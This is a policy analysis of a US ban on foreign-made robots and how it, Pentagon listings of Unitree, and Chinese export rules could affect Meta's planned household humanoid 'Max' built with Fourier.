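The agencies behind the determination give two main reasons. One is that robots collect data that foreign intelligence services could use to watch Americans, and that an attacker could "remotely commandeer the robots". The other is that if American companies rely on foreign-made robots, a foreign government could disrupt the economy by cutting off the supply.

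The first concern is realistic for a robot like Max. A robot that puts away laundry needs to see inside bedrooms and wardrobes, and it may hear private conversations. An attacker who took control could listen in and also use the robot to open a door. According to Sidley, the determination cites a vulnerability discovered in 2026 that exposed camera feeds and floor maps from thousands of household robots.

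But the cost test is a poor measure of this risk, because making a gearbox in the United States does not protect the camera feed. A robot with mostly American components could count as domestic even if its Chinese software was insecure, and a robot with a Chinese body could not, even if it ran only Meta's software. A security audit would address spying and hijacking more directly. It would have to cover the body too, because firmware in a motor controller could also contain a flaw or a hidden command.

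The test addresses the worry about dependence much better. China makes most of the world's humanoids and many of their parts, and its magnet restrictions have already disrupted Tesla's work on Optimus. Requiring American components gives manufacturers a reason to build up suppliers at home. It also makes American robots more expensive in the meantime, and a company that can't find a reasonably priced American motor may not build the robot.

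Ariyan Kabir, chief executive of the American company GrayMatter Robotics, supports the ban. In a Fortune opinion article, *GrayMatter Robotics CEO*, Kabir (2026) argues that the FCC was right. His company gives him an interest in the outcome, but he concedes the policy's main limit, which is that protection alone won't win the robotics race.

### The objections

Much of the ban's harm may fall on American researchers. Harvard, MIT, Amazon and Nvidia have bought Chinese robots for research through RoboStore, the main North American distributor for Unitree, according to Ars Technica's *US distributor of China’s most popular humanoid robots pivots after US ban* (2026). They can keep their robots and buy more of any model the FCC has already authorised, but the harm grows as those models age. The ban also covers Unitree's new H2 Plus, the research robot it designed with Nvidia, unless the FCC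 authorised it before 28 July.

RoboStore now plans to make its own robots on Long Island. Supporters of the ban can cite this as the result they wanted, but one distributor's plan is little evidence of whether American factories can match Unitree's prices.

China's government objects for different reasons. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and said protectionism would hurt American companies and consumers without making the country more competitive. The commerce ministry said the ban would disrupt supply chains and threatened to retaliate, according to ChinaTechNews' *China fumes as US moves to restrict foreign-made robots, power inverters* (2026). Beijing is defending its own exporters, but Mao's point about competitiveness resembles Kabir's.

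The ban may also do little to slow China's industry, because Chinese manufacturers can still sell at home and in other countries, and can still sell their older models in the United States. Losing partners like Meta might hurt them more, because such partners bring AI expertise as well as orders.

### The Pentagon and Unitree

The FCC's ban does not restrict purchases by the federal government, but Congress may. The defence bill that the House of Representatives passed on 22 July would bar the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries, including China, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List*.

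The Pentagon has also put Unitree on its list of companies it considers linked to China's military. The listing mainly restricts the Pentagon's own contracts and does not bar private companies from buying Unitree robots. But Meta would have difficulty getting conditional approval for a household robot with a Unitree body, because the Pentagon also decides on those approvals.

This is a possible reason to prefer Fourier, though it is not among the five in TechNode's analysis. Members of Congress had been pressing for action against Unitree since 2025, so Meta could have weighed the risk before it chose a partner, but no one has reported that it did. Fourier's advantage may also be temporary. Its investors include funds backed by the Shanghai government, and the Pentagon could decide to examine it too.

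### Chinese rules could also get in the way

EqualOcean's *The Real Bottleneck in Embodied AI*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese authorities were reviewing in early 2026 whether Meta's $2 billion deal to buy Manus, a start-up with Chinese links, broke China's technology export rules. Meta had announced the deal shortly before.

Meta is not known to be buying any part of Fourier, so the case is only a partial precedent. But the review concerned technology leaving China, which can happen without a takeover, and China's export rules also cover licences, technical services and joint development. A finished Max shipped to California is a product, whereas the drawings of its joints and the source code of its balance controller are technology. Fourier might need permission to hand these over if they fell into a restricted category, though it is unclear whether they do.

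The two countries' rules could therefore work against Meta together. To sell the robot in the United States without special approval, Meta would have to move production there and replace many of the Chinese components. It would need detailed designs from Fourier to do that, and Chinese authorities could review such a transfer. Both problems are less serious if Meta only orders a few prototypes.

Chinese retaliation is another risk. If Beijing acted on the commerce ministry's threat by restricting exports of motors or magnets, the restrictions would disrupt an American assembly line more than Fourier's factory, which can buy its parts inside China.

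Neither government appears to have commented publicly on Max. The nearest thing to an official Chinese view is Liu and Tao's article in the state-owned Global Times, which presents the project as a natural form of cooperation. Beijing would probably not have let a state newspaper praise the project if it had already decided to stop it. But the article came out within days of the first report on Max, and Liu and Tao did not discuss what technology Fourier might be giving Meta.
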